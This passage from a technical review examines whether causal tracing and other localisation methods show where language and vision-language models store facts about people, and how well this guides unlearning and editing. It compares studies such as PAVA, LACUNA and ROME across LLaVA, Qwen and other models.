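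Editing the vision encoder instead can also work, as *AIM* shows. The KAIST group tested both *AIM* and PAVA on ReMem, a second benchmark of invented people, by making LLaVA forget one person. On new images and questions about that person, the share of answers with the right keywords fell from 93 per cent to 38 with PAVA and to 45 with *AIM*. For the people LLaVA was meant to remember, 96 per cent of answers had the right keywords after PAVA and 77 per cent after *AIM*, although the wording of *AIM*'s answers stayed closer to the originals. The methods differ in much more than the weights they train. *AIM*, for example, relies on Fisher values computed from all the people before the deletion request.

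At 10 per cent, PAVA forgets much less. On Qwen it lowers Correctness for the people to forget from 89 to 73, while NPO lowers it to 68, a difference within the margin of error for 100 questions. For the other people, PAVA lowers Correctness by 4.5 points to 78.4 and NPO lowers it by 18.7 points to 64.2, a difference larger than the margin of error. LLaVA shows the same pattern. PAVA is therefore still the more selective method, but this is of limited use to the people who asked for deletion, because the model still states something true in 73 of 100 answers about them.

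Ko and colleagues lowered the learning rates for the 10 per cent runs because the models were closer to collapse, and this may be why PAVA produced so little forgetting. They plotted retention against forgetting only at 5 per cent. The same plot at 10 per cent would show whether PAVA could produce more forgetting with more training, and how much other knowledge the model would lose.

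## Does knowing where a fact is stored tell you where to change it?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layer where causal tracing placed a fact in a text model barely predicted the layer where an edit to that fact would work. They were testing the assumption that the best weights to change are the ones that hold the fact, which is the basis for using tracing to choose layers to edit.

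### 652 facts in GPT-J

GPT-J is a text model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that it completed correctly, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain, and traced each one through the MLP layers. Then they used ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method, to make the model give a false answer, such as "Sweden", by changing a single MLP layer. They repeated each edit at nine depths and scored it by the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If the probability of "Sweden" rose from 0.10 to 0.91, the score was 0.81 / 0.90, or 0.9.

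The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of editing it there was −0.13, and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. It should have been positive if tracing showed where to edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect for each fact raised this to 94.8 per cent.

The 94.7 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every depth except the last layer. Most of the variation must therefore come from failures in that layer. Nearly every edit worked in the other layers, so tracing had little left to explain. But tracing also added little when the choice of layer left more variation unexplained. When Hase and colleagues erased facts, instead of replacing them, by ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, the choice of layer explained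 64.3 per cent of the variation and tracing added only 0.3 points. Erasing is the closest of their tasks to unlearning.

They also tried a task designed to resemble causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name, as tracing does, and trained the model to give the right answer anyway. Tracing helped most on this task, but added only about 3 points. Looking only at the 74 facts whose traced effects were concentrated in a few layers didn't help either.

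### Overriding a fact

Suppose that layer 10 adds 4 to the number in the residual stream that favours "Oslo" whenever it detects Lena Forsberg's name. Training layer 20 to add 10 for "Lima" in response to the same name would change the model's answer to "Lima", even though layer 10 still adds 4 for "Oslo". Editing layer 5 could also work, by changing the vector so that layer 10 no longer detects the name. Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind, in which many layers could store a fact but only some happen to do so.

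One edit to GPT-2 XL seems to have overridden a stored fact rather than replaced it. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows how a model's most probable next word changes from layer to layer. Given "Elon Musk was born in", the unedited model first had a word linked to South Africa among its top ten at layer 39, and "South" reached first place at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already in first place at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the old birthplace where the model stored it, one would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth as the old one.

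An override may be enough to correct an outdated fact, but not to satisfy a deletion request. Hase and colleagues' erasure scores measure only the probability of the answer, so they can't show whether an edit removed a fact or only overrode it.

### One fact and the average fact

The claim that failed in GPT-J concerns individual facts. Ko and colleagues rely on a different claim, because they average the traced effects over many people and then train the same layers for everyone. The average can point to good layers even when the traces of individual facts don't. In this invented example, tracing is right on average but wrong about Marco Silva:

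| | Traced effect, layer 10 | Traced effect, layer 20 | Edit success, layer 10 | Edit success, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forsberg | 0.6 | 0.1 | 95% | 60% |
| Silva | 0.2 | 0.3 | 95% | 60% |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 | 95% | 60% |

Silva's trace points to layer 20, but the edit works less well there than at layer 10. Using layer 10 for both people would therefore work better than following each person's trace. Hase and colleagues recommend much the same for GPT-J. Even in the task that resembled tracing, they found that always choosing an early-to-middle MLP layer worked better than following the trace of each fact.

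The failure with single facts may be partly because a single trace is unreliable. Benz and colleagues traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris through GPT-2 XL with three wordings. The peak was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a sentence about the most iconic structure in Paris. For the Space Needle, the peak moved between layers 18 and 14. A measurement that shifts by up to eight layers with the wording can't predict much about a particular layer. These are a few hand-picked examples, though, and the peaks tended to fall in the same broad region.

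Park and Jo tested the claim about averages in their two main diffusion models. They edited 500 facts in blocks of four neighbouring MLP layers, moving the block up one layer at a time, and compared the success rate at each depth with the average traced effect there. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA, where tracing ordered the blocks almost exactly by editing success, but only 0.33 in Dream.

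Faulty tracing doesn't explain the low figure, because two other ways of locating the facts in Dream each had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the trace. The traced effect fell after the early-to-middle layers, but edits kept working well over a much broader range. When many blocks work about equally well, their ranking depends on small differences, so the correlation can be low even if the traced layers are a good choice. In Dream, tracing led to layers where edits worked but didn't show that edits would work in other layers too. Park and Jo chose the layers for their main experiments by trying the edits directly, which takes more work than tracing but shows where edits succeed.

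### Lookup and readout

The localisation method also matters. Causal tracing ranks components by their effect on the final answer, so it can rank those that read a fact out above those that supply it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tried to target the supplying layers instead, using Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B and facts about which of three sports an athlete plays.

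To find the layers, they trained probes to read the athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors at each depth. They inferred that the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply were looking up the sport and adding it to the residual stream. They then trained only those MLPs to make the model give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, and compared the result with training the same number of parameters in components selected by causal tracing.

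Edits guided by causal tracing and edits to the lookup layers could both change the answer to the original prompt. But when Guo and colleagues asked for the sport in a multiple-choice question, the models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer more often than any others, by over 40 per cent. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This brought back as much as 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers.

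The probes suggest why, since they could still detect the original sport in the early layers with almost 100 per cent accuracy after edits guided by causal tracing. The model seems to have still looked up the original sport and then overridden it. Guo and colleagues also used probes to choose the lookup layers, so this evidence is less independent than the multiple-choice and retraining results.

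The advantage wasn't universal. Changing the sport of every basketball player at once, for example, worked about equally well with most choices of components. One rule such as "basketball becomes golf" may be enough for that task, and a model can apply it at the readout stage without changing what it stores about individual athletes.

Ko and colleagues used causal tracing, which did badly here, but they ranked only MLPs, and only by their effect at the image tokens. That excludes the readout at the last token, so the MLPs they selected may be closer to Guo and colleagues' lookup layers than to the components that ordinary tracing selects. Training probes to predict residence or occupation from activations at the image tokens would help to check this. If accuracy on people the probes were not trained on rose steeply in layers 7 to 12 of LLaVA, those layers would probably be supplying the facts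 and not only recognising the faces.

### Unlearning in the right weights and the wrong ones

All these studies have to infer where the model stores a fact, so if an edit guided by a trace fails, the trace may have been wrong or location may not matter. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) told these possibilities apart by choosing the storage location themselves.

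The researchers used two text models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, setting aside a tenth of the questions to be forgotten later. They first fine-tuned each model on the other nine-tenths. Then they chose 10 per cent of the value vectors at random from all the MLP layers and taught the model the remaining tenth by changing only those vectors. Finally, they made the model unlearn that tenth by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10 per cent.

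Unlearning worked just as well in the wrong vectors as in the right ones. The researchers measured how much a model retained at each level of forgetting and summarised the curve as a single score, where higher is better. With NPO, Llama scored 0.619 in the right vectors and 0.625 in the wrong ones, and OLMo scored 0.639 and 0.638. They also tried three other unlearning methods and a second measure, and none of the 16 comparisons came near statistical significance.

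Lee and colleagues then ran a test that should have favoured the right vectors. They trained each MLP layer to reproduce its outputs from before the model learned about the unwanted authors. Training the wrong vectors worked about as well as training the right ones, so one vector can override another within a single layer. If one value vector adds 3 for "Oslo" when Forsberg's name appears, another vector in that layer that responds to the same name can learn to add −3. The layer's output no longer favours "Oslo", but the original 3 is still in the weights.

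*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, concludes that the experiment casts doubt on any causal link between localisation and success. That conclusion is too broad. Lee and colleagues measured only outputs and didn't test whether the forgotten facts were easier to bring back after unlearning in the wrong vectors. They also drew both sets of vectors from the whole model, so each set included about a tenth of the vectors in every layer. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether layers 7 to 12 are a better place to edit than layers 20 to 25.

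### A ground truth for storage

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also fixed the location in advance, but tested whether forgotten facts return. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 per cent of the weights in all but the last two layers. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight. With 1 or 2 per cent of the weights per group, the models didn't memorise the details well enough to be useful.

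The researchers chose three groups to be forgotten and three to be kept, so 15 per cent of these weights held the information to remove. They ran several unlearning methods and checked which weights each had changed. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right 15 per cent gets a higher score for change than one from elsewhere. An AUC of 1 means the method changed the right weights most, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

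The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The last two columns give the percentage of answer tokens that the model still predicted correctly.

| Method | How it chooses weights | AUC | People to forget | People to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Layers 4 to 8, based on earlier causal tracing | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| MemFlex | Parts of the model where gradients for the two groups differ | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 |
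| SimNPO | No restriction | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| OracleGrad | The right weights, known in advance | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 |

OracleGrad is plain gradient difference restricted to the right weights, so its high AUC follows from its design, but its other results do not. It caused the most forgetting and preserved everything about the other people. In the larger model, it lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 1.5 points, while SimNPO lowered it by 28.8.

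Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on the details of other invented people and asked 200 times for each forgotten detail. The models leaked many of the email addresses after unlearning with AlphaEdit or MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad. But SimNPO prevented leaks of phone and driver's licence numbers as well as OracleGrad did, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex.

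AlphaEdit's score of 0.500 is weak evidence about causal tracing. Every layer it could edit contained the same share of the right weights, so even a perfect choice of layers would have scored about 0.5 unless the method also found the right weights within them. Boglioni and colleagues checked precision within the edited parts and found it was no better. SimNPO's score is more informative because SimNPO could change any weight, and training still hardly favoured the ones that held the information.

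OracleGrad's strong results seem to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found no benefit from knowing the right vectors. The difference may lie in the relearning test, which only Boglioni and colleagues ran. If unlearning in the wrong weights merely cancels a fact, later training can disturb the cancellation and bring the fact back. But OracleGrad also used a different training objective from the other methods, and that objective was not tested on an equally large set of wrong weights. Such a test would show how much of OracleGrad's advantage comes from location. If relearning brought back no more facts after unlearning in the wrong weights than in the right ones, Lee and colleagues' conclusion would extend to relearning.

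### Where localisation has helped

So far, localisation has helped most in choosing a broad range of layers to change for many facts at once, and much less in choosing a single layer for a single fact. Its benefits have also been clearer when researchers reworded the questions or tried to teach the model the forgotten facts again than when they only checked the original answer. PAVA's advantage over NPO in the KAIST relearning test fits this pattern, although the two methods differ in more than which layers they change.

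Localisation can also limit damage to the rest of the model. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) describes a method for removing knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Its tracing tests both whether a component is needed for an answer and whether it can restore the answer. On Qwen3-8B, the method kept 95.8 per cent of general performance, compared with 87.4 per cent for gradient ascent on the whole model, at a similar level of forgetting. But the method also steers its updates away from directions that matter to other abilities, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the choice of components.

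Varying the number of parameters changed is a better test of that choice. When Das and Roy allowed changes to the top 1 per cent of parameters, accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 62.1 to 41.2 per cent, and the model kept 96.1 per cent of its general performance. Allowing changes to 5 per cent lowered accuracy by only another 2.4 points, and the model kept 91.8 per cent of its general performance. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore required changing few parameters, though a comparison with a random 1 per cent would help show whether it mattered which ones were changed.

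*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about where a fact is stored as only one input in deciding which weights to update. That seems the right way to use a trace. It can narrow the search to a few candidate regions, and researchers can then choose between them by making trial edits.

### A test with known storage in LLaVA

Lee et al. and Boglioni et al. both spread the facts over nearly all the layers of text models. The KAIST study raises a different question, about layer depth in a model that processes photographs. To test it with facts whose location is known, researchers would have to put the facts into particular layers of LLaVA.

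Researchers could first fine-tune LLaVA on the 475 people of the retain set, with adapters in every decoder layer, and merge the adapters into the weights. They would then make four copies and teach each one about the other 25 people, using new adapters on the MLPs of only eight layers: layers 0 to 7 in the first copy, 8 to 15 in the second, 16 to 23 in the third and 24 to 31 in the fourth. Removing the new adapters would restore a model that had never learned about those 25 people. Its score on questions about them would be the guessing baseline that the KAIST results lack.

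The next step would be to trace all four copies without using the known location. If tracing finds stored facts, its peak should move with the adapters. If the peak stays at layers 7 to 12 even when the addresses are in layers 16 to 23, the trace is probably detecting where LLaVA processes faces. The tracing would need to cover MLPs at the last token as well as at the image tokens, because attention may already have moved the identity to the last token by layer 16.

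They would then unlearn the 25 people in each of the four blocks of each copy, 16 combinations in all, and plot retention against forgetting at several learning rates. If the best block is always the one with the adapters, the best place to edit is where the facts are stored. If layers 8 to 15 are best in all four copies, the middle layers are a good place to edit for some reason other than storage, and PAVA's success would be weak evidence that facts are stored there. If every block works equally well, Lee and colleagues' result holds for whole layers too.

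Finally, the researchers would retrain each unlearned model on some of the 25 people and test it on the others. They should do the same with the model that had never learned about any of them, since retraining may improve its guesses too. If an unlearned model improved more than that model did, it would mean that the unlearning had not removed all the information about these people.

The main practical difficulty is that some blocks may be unable to learn the facts. The highest layers might get too little information about a face, and Boglioni and colleagues' failures with small masks show that too few weights can also prevent learning. A copy that can't answer the questions can't be used for tracing, so the researchers would have to train the copies to similar accuracy and repeat the procedure with several seeds.

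Even a clear result would show only whether tracing can find facts that someone has confined to one block, and ordinary fine-tuning may spread facts over many. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge the same limit and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training where possible. A developer who had done this for Forsberg would know which weights to remove if she asked for deletion, but no such record exists for people whose details are already spread through a pretrained model.

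## Do the same layers turn up in other models?

Knowing in advance which layers to edit would help anyone who has to delete a person's details from a new model. If the same layers matter for every person a model has stored facts about, one trace per model is enough. If models share only the broad pattern of storing facts about people in early-to-middle MLPs, each one still has to be traced. If the exact layers are also the same across models, a new model doesn't have to be traced at all. The evidence is strongest for the same layers mattering across people within a model, weaker for a broad pattern shared across models, and weakest for the exact layers being the same.

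### Different people in one model

Ko and colleagues compared traces of five separate groups of 25 people in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (the default forget set and four others) to see whether the choice of layers depends on the people traced.

Across the ten pairs of the five groups, the correlation between two groups' rankings of the MLP layers averaged 0.947 and never fell below 0.929. Two groups shared an average of 6.6 of their top seven layers, while two random sets of seven from layers 2 to 27 would share about 1.9. Tracing the larger forget set, with 10 per cent of the people, or the full set of profiles gave the same seven layers as the default set.

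The researchers conclude that the band is largely a property of the model and not of the people they traced. That seems right for averages over 25 people, but one person's trace may peak elsewhere, since individual differences can cancel out in a group average. The model also learned about all the groups in one fine-tuning run, from profiles with the same headings. Fine-tuning a second copy of Qwen with another random seed would show whether the band is a property of Qwen or only of this copy.

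### Three models, three sets of layers

Ko and colleagues used the same tracing rule to select a quarter of the decoder's MLP layers in each of three models. In the table, the bottom layer has a depth of 0 per cent and the top layer 100 per cent.

| Model | Decoder layers | Selected MLP layers | Range of depth | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 7–10, 13–15, 18 | 23–58% | 38% |
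| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 7–13 | 26–48% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 8, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18, 20–22 | 23–63% | 46% |

"Early-to-middle" is a fair description of LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, where only one of the 15 selected layers is in the upper half of the decoder. "Middle" would be more accurate for Qwen3-VL, where four of the nine selected layers are in the upper half and eight are in the middle third. None of the three models has a selected layer in the top third.

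The exact layers differ between models. Only layers 8 and 13 appear in all three sets, and the two Qwen models share three layers, fewer than either shares with LLaVA. Adjusting for the number of layers helps only a little. Scaling Qwen2.5-VL's band to 36 layers gives layers 9 to 17, which include four of the nine that tracing selected in Qwen3-VL. A random set of nine would include between two and three on average. Ko and colleagues say that the layers must be identified again for each model.

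Even within LLaVA, the choice of eight layers is somewhat uncertain. The rule selected layer 18 but not layers 11 and 12, so layer 18 must have had a larger effect, even though layers 11 and 12 are inside the reported peak. The researchers don't explain this. The effect may dip inside the peak, or they may have used different sets of questions to identify the peak and to rank the layers. The rule also selects a quarter of the layers whether the peak is sharp or broad, so the last few selected may barely differ from those left out. Repeating the test with different groups of people would therefore tell us more in LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, whose selected layers are scattered, than it did in Qwen2.5-VL, where they form a continuous block.

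Qwen3-VL is also the best model for testing whether tracing is needed. In Qwen2.5-VL, the second quarter of the decoder contains the same layers that tracing selects, so no experiment on that model can compare the two methods. In Qwen3-VL, the second quarter is layers 9 to 17, and the methods differ on five of those nine layers. Training each set of layers with the same loss and learning rate would show which is the better target.

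### What has been repeated, and where

The three models have not had the same tests:

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weight transplant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fisher overlap | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tracing of different groups of people | No | Yes | No |
| Unlearning in differently ranked layers | No | Yes | No |
| Complete PAVA method | Yes | Yes | Yes |

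Tracing gave broadly the same results in both Qwen models as in LLaVA, for attention as well as for MLPs. In Qwen2.5-VL, as in LLaVA, copying the MLP weights alone recovered most of what copying both MLP and attention weights did, with the largest gains in early-to-middle layers. Nobody has tried copying weights in Qwen3-VL, whose layers differ most from the expected pattern, so the claim that the traced layers store facts has been tested only in LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL.

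PAVA's results on Qwen3-VL are mixed. Ko and colleagues made the model forget 5 per cent of the people and reported each method at the point in training with the best balance of forgetting and retention:

| Method | Forget Correctness | Retain Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 82.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 40 | 39.3 |
| NPO, whole decoder | 62 | 62.1 |
| PAVA | 62 | 75.1 |
| Gradient difference, with a retain set | 62 | 84.2 |

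PAVA removed exactly as much information about the targeted people as NPO did. On questions about everyone else, the model scored 13 points higher after PAVA than after NPO. If the researchers asked all 950 retain questions, that difference is about six standard errors, far too large to be chance in the choice of questions. But after PAVA, 31 of the model's 50 answers about the targeted people still included a true detail, a score of 62. On Qwen2.5-VL, PAVA lowered that score from 84 to 36.

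The better retention could come from PAVA's visual anchor rather than the choice of layers, since Ko and colleagues didn't test the layers without the anchor on this model. The forgetting might be weak because facts are more widely spread in Qwen3-VL, so that nine MLP layers hold a smaller share of them, but NPO could change the whole decoder and did no better. A learning rate poorly suited to this model would have the same effect.

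### Early attention in Qwen's text models

The most direct challenge to the idea that models generally store facts in MLPs comes from the Qwen family's text models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. For each model, they took 100 factual sentences that it completed correctly and examined the last token of the subject's name. Their three tests gave conflicting results for Qwen.

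Their restoration test is ordinary causal tracing with noise. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP layers had the clearest effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, restoring early attention layers had the clearest effect, and most of attention's effect came from a single layer near the input.

They then repeated the severing test that Meng and colleagues had used on GPT-2 XL, applying it to the layers where the effect of attention or of the MLPs was most concentrated:

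| Model | Recovery lost without attention | Recovery lost without MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure Qwen depends on MLPs as heavily as the others do, and hardly at all on attention.

For the knockout test, they set the output of attention or the MLPs to zero in five neighbouring layers. They measured the effect on enrichment much as Geva and colleagues had, but also counted words that were only close in meaning to those on Wikipedia. Knocking out early MLPs reduced enrichment the most in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In the Qwen models, knocking out early attention also caused a large drop.

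Choe and colleagues trust the knockout more than the severing test. They argue that when one route through attention is blocked, information can take another, so severing makes attention look less important than it is. A simpler explanation for the low figures may be that the severing test restores the vector at only one token of the name and leaves the others noisy. The information attention brings from those other tokens is then corrupted with or without severing, so severing attention changes little.

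The knockout has the opposite weakness, because early attention joins the parts of a name such as "Michael Jordan", and removing it would ruin recall even if the MLPs stored every fact. All three results fit the idea that attention first puts the name together and MLPs then supply the facts.

This may not be the full explanation, because Qwen's early attention still stood out when the researchers repeated the restoration test with single-token subjects, which don't have to be assembled from several tokens. The result suggests that Qwen uses early attention differently from GPT-2, but it doesn't prove that early attention stores facts, since attention can also pass on a token's own information.

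The cause of the difference is unknown. Choe and colleagues compared the width of the MLPs, the number of attention heads, the type of attention, the tokeniser and the vocabulary size, and none of them predicted where recall was concentrated. For instance, LLaMA-3.1-8B and LLaMA-3.2-1B both rely on MLPs, though the first has wider MLPs than Qwen2.5-14B and the second has narrower ones than Qwen2.5-1.5B. A better clue is that most of the DeepSeek models, made by further training Qwen or LLaMA models, behaved like the model they started from. But the two families don't divide cleanly. In the knockout test, LLaMA-3.2-3B also depended on early attention, and the 7B DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

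*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) also finds large differences between models of similar size from different families. It traces factual recall to layer 4 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, while in the Pythia models recall is spread over many layers and attention heads, with the strongest signal in the final layers. Disabling one component disrupted recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it took disabling 50 to do so in Pythia-1.4B.

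### Can both Qwen results be right?

If the pattern passes from a base model to its descendants, Qwen2.5-VL might have inherited Qwen's reliance on early attention. That would not necessarily contradict Ko and colleagues. In the larger Qwen text models, Choe and colleagues' restoration test showed that early MLPs and early attention both contributed. Park and Jo likewise found that the main site in Qwen2.5-7B was in the MLPs, with early attention contributing less. When they tested edits directly, the best four MLP layers to change were 7 to 10, all among the layers Ko and colleagues selected in Qwen2.5-VL. The match may be partly luck, because edits worked over a wide range of layers, but it would be odd if MLPs played no part in storing those facts.

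The photographs may also make a difference. The vision encoder has already combined their patches, so early attention in the decoder may have less to combine than it does with a written name.

The KAIST experiments on Qwen2.5-VL don't rule out an important role for early attention, though. The attention layers that Ko and colleagues trained for comparison were in the middle-to-late part of the decoder, so their poor results aren't evidence about the early ones that Choe and colleagues single out. The transplant is better evidence for MLPs, but it involved facts learned through fine-tuning, which may be stored in different weights from the facts Qwen learned in pretraining.

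Two additions to the KAIST experiments would help. One is to copy only the attention weights of layers 0 to 6 into the base Qwen2.5-VL and measure how much of the answer's score this restores. The other is to run the unlearning on the same attention layers, with adapters large enough to match the parameter count of the MLP run.

### Questions asked aloud

Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied an audio-language model, Qwen2-Audio-7B, in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*. The model combines an audio encoder with a language model, much as LLaVA combines a vision encoder with one. They turned written factual prompts, such as "Metropolitan France's capital", into synthetic speech and asked the model to complete them. To corrupt a prompt, they located the stretch of sound containing the subject and added noise to its representation as it entered the audio encoder.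 They then restored nine neighbouring layers at a time, in the encoder and in the decoder, for 350 facts the model had answered correctly.

Restoring the MLPs separately had the largest effect in the middle layers of the decoder, while restoring attention had smaller effects over many layers. This broadly matches the KAIST pattern, even though this model receives neither photographs nor written names. The location is only approximate, because the window covered nine layers.

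For hidden states, by contrast, the strongest effect on one of the two sets of facts was in the encoder, at about layers 25 to 31. The researchers conclude that the encoder and decoder store the facts jointly, but the tracing doesn't establish that. Restoring the encoder's late layers gives the decoder a nearly clean version of the words "Metropolitan France", and the decoder could then supply "Paris" by itself.

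Chung and colleagues' edits offer some further evidence that the encoder stores facts, but they have the same difficulty. They changed the model's answers by editing one layer and scored each edit on whether the new answer appeared, whether it survived rewording, and whether related facts stayed the same. Editing the encoder scored 71.4, editing the decoder 64.1, and editing both 77.6. An edit to the encoder could succeed by changing the information about the subject that reaches the decoder, without changing the place where the fact is stored. In the decoder, editing the layer that tracing ranked third for the subject's last word also worked better than editing the layer it ranked first, scoring 63.9 against 56.5.

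The study does reveal a gap in the KAIST evidence. Ko and colleagues traced and transplanted only decoder layers, so neither test could have found facts in the vision encoder. The audio facts also weren't chosen for being about people, and recognising a speaker by voice would be closer to recognising a face.

### Designs still to test

LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL all have seven or eight billion parameters and a similar design. Several other kinds of multimodal model appear to have no comparable study of where they store facts about people, and the method would have to change for some of them.

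In models with cross-attention, such as Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, the photograph doesn't enter the decoder's sequence as tokens, and extra attention blocks let the text positions read from the image. The decoder therefore has no MLP outputs at image tokens to restore, so PAVA's rule for selecting layers has nothing to rank. Facts about a person in a photograph would have to enter at the text tokens, perhaps in the MLPs just above each cross-attention block. Venhoff and colleagues measured how well this model recalls facts, 31 per cent from pictures against 36 per cent for its text version, but didn't trace the recall to particular layers.

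Natively multimodal models learn from images and text together from the start. The closest result to a localisation in this group is Venhoff and colleagues' early site in Gemma-3-12B, but it concerns general facts. Other native models may work differently. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) reports that in Chameleon and Emu3, information about the image reaches the text mainly through one token that marks the image's end. Blocking attention to that token did more harm than blocking attention to all the image tokens. In LLaVA, the information travels through many image tokens. A trace of Chameleon would therefore have to treat the end marker as a separate group. The marker might play the same role as the last token of a name in text, as the single place where information about the person is gathered.

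Mixture-of-experts models replace each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) traced factual recall in two such text models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128 experts per token in each layer, the strongest effect was in layer 44 of 48, and one expert accounted for about half of it. In Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of eight experts, they selected layer 19 of 32, where no single expert stood out but the pair together did better than other pairs.

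The layer 44 result is consistent with the early-to-middle pattern, because Lu and colleagues restored activations only at the last token of the prompt, where dense models also have a late site. They didn't test the subject's name, and they state that their results don't identify where knowledge is stored.

A single photograph could involve most of the experts in a layer. If a model with Qwen3's experts received 576 image tokens, as LLaVA does, each layer would assign tokens to experts 4,608 times, an average of 36 per expert. Researchers who found the right layer would still have to work out which experts to edit. A weight transplant would also be harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may also have changed which experts process a face.

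It is also unknown whether the same layers turn up in larger models. Venhoff and colleagues tested recall in models of up to 124 billion parameters, but the largest they traced was LLaVA-1.5-13B. In the models they traced, a large gap between recall from pictures and recall from text went with a missing early site, which suggests what to expect in larger models for facts from pretraining. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 53 per cent from pictures, against 49 per cent for its text version from text, so it may well have an early site. Pixtral-Large, with 124 billion parameters, scored 56 against 68 per cent and may not. Researchers could check both because their weights are public, but they can't check GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were also in the comparison.

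A set of layers identified from photographs may be incomplete for models that reason in writing before they answer. When Venhoff and colleagues prompted models to reason step by step, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from pictures rose from 28 to 43 per cent and Pixtral-Large's from 56 to 71, while LLaVA-1.5-7B's fell by a point. The gains probably arose because the models wrote down whom or what the picture showed and then recalled facts from those words. If Qwen first wrote "This is Lena Forsberg", the rest of its answer could depend on the layers that process written names. A trace of such a model would have to include the tokens it generates before answering, and an edit to the layers that matter for her photograph might leave the model able to recall the original fact from her written name.

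## Is a person stored once, and do invented people stand for real ones?

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, MLPs have their strongest effect in layers 0 to 5 when a question gives a person's name and in layers 7 to 12 when it shows a photograph, even though the right answer is the same. If the model stored Lena Forsberg's address in one place, one might expect both of Ko and colleagues' traces to show the strongest effect in the same layers.

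The gap has at least three possible explanations. The model may store two copies of the address, one tied to her name and one to her face. It may store a single copy and retrieve it by a different route for each cue. Or the bands may only show where the decoder starts to use any name or photograph, whatever the question.

A single copy can't simply be stored in the photograph band. If layer 10's MLP looked up the address once either the name or the photograph had identified Forsberg, restoring that MLP at her name would bring back "Oslo", and the name trace would peak there too. The model would have to use a shared copy somewhere else, perhaps at the last token, where Nief and colleagues found late recall in text models.

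Three tests would help to tell the explanations apart:

| Explanation | Copy only the MLPs of layers 0–5 into the base model | Unlearn by photograph, then ask by name | Trace questions about initials or hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | Name questions improve | The fact remains | Different bands |
| One copy, two routes | Little improvement | The fact disappears, unless the edit only blocked the photograph's route | Different bands |
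| Processing of the cue | Little improvement | No clear prediction | The same bands |

The KAIST transplant doesn't answer the question, because Ko and colleagues compared its peak only with the band for photographs. However, they also ran an experiment similar to the unlearning test.

### Unlearning by name, then by photograph

On a subset of MLLMU-Bench, Ko and colleagues made LLaVA forget people first through name questions and then through image questions. One version trained the whole decoder both times. The localised versions trained only the MLPs that ranked highest for names, and afterwards only those that ranked highest for photographs, with or without PAVA's visual anchor. All figures are percentages:

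| Stage | Measure | Before | Whole decoder | Localised, no anchor | Localised, with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After names | Forget set, name questions, blanks filled correctly | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| After names | Retain set, name questions, blanks filled correctly | 19 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| After names | Retain set, name questions, Relevance | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| After photographs | Forget set, image questions, Correctness | 72 | 64 | 38 | 38 |
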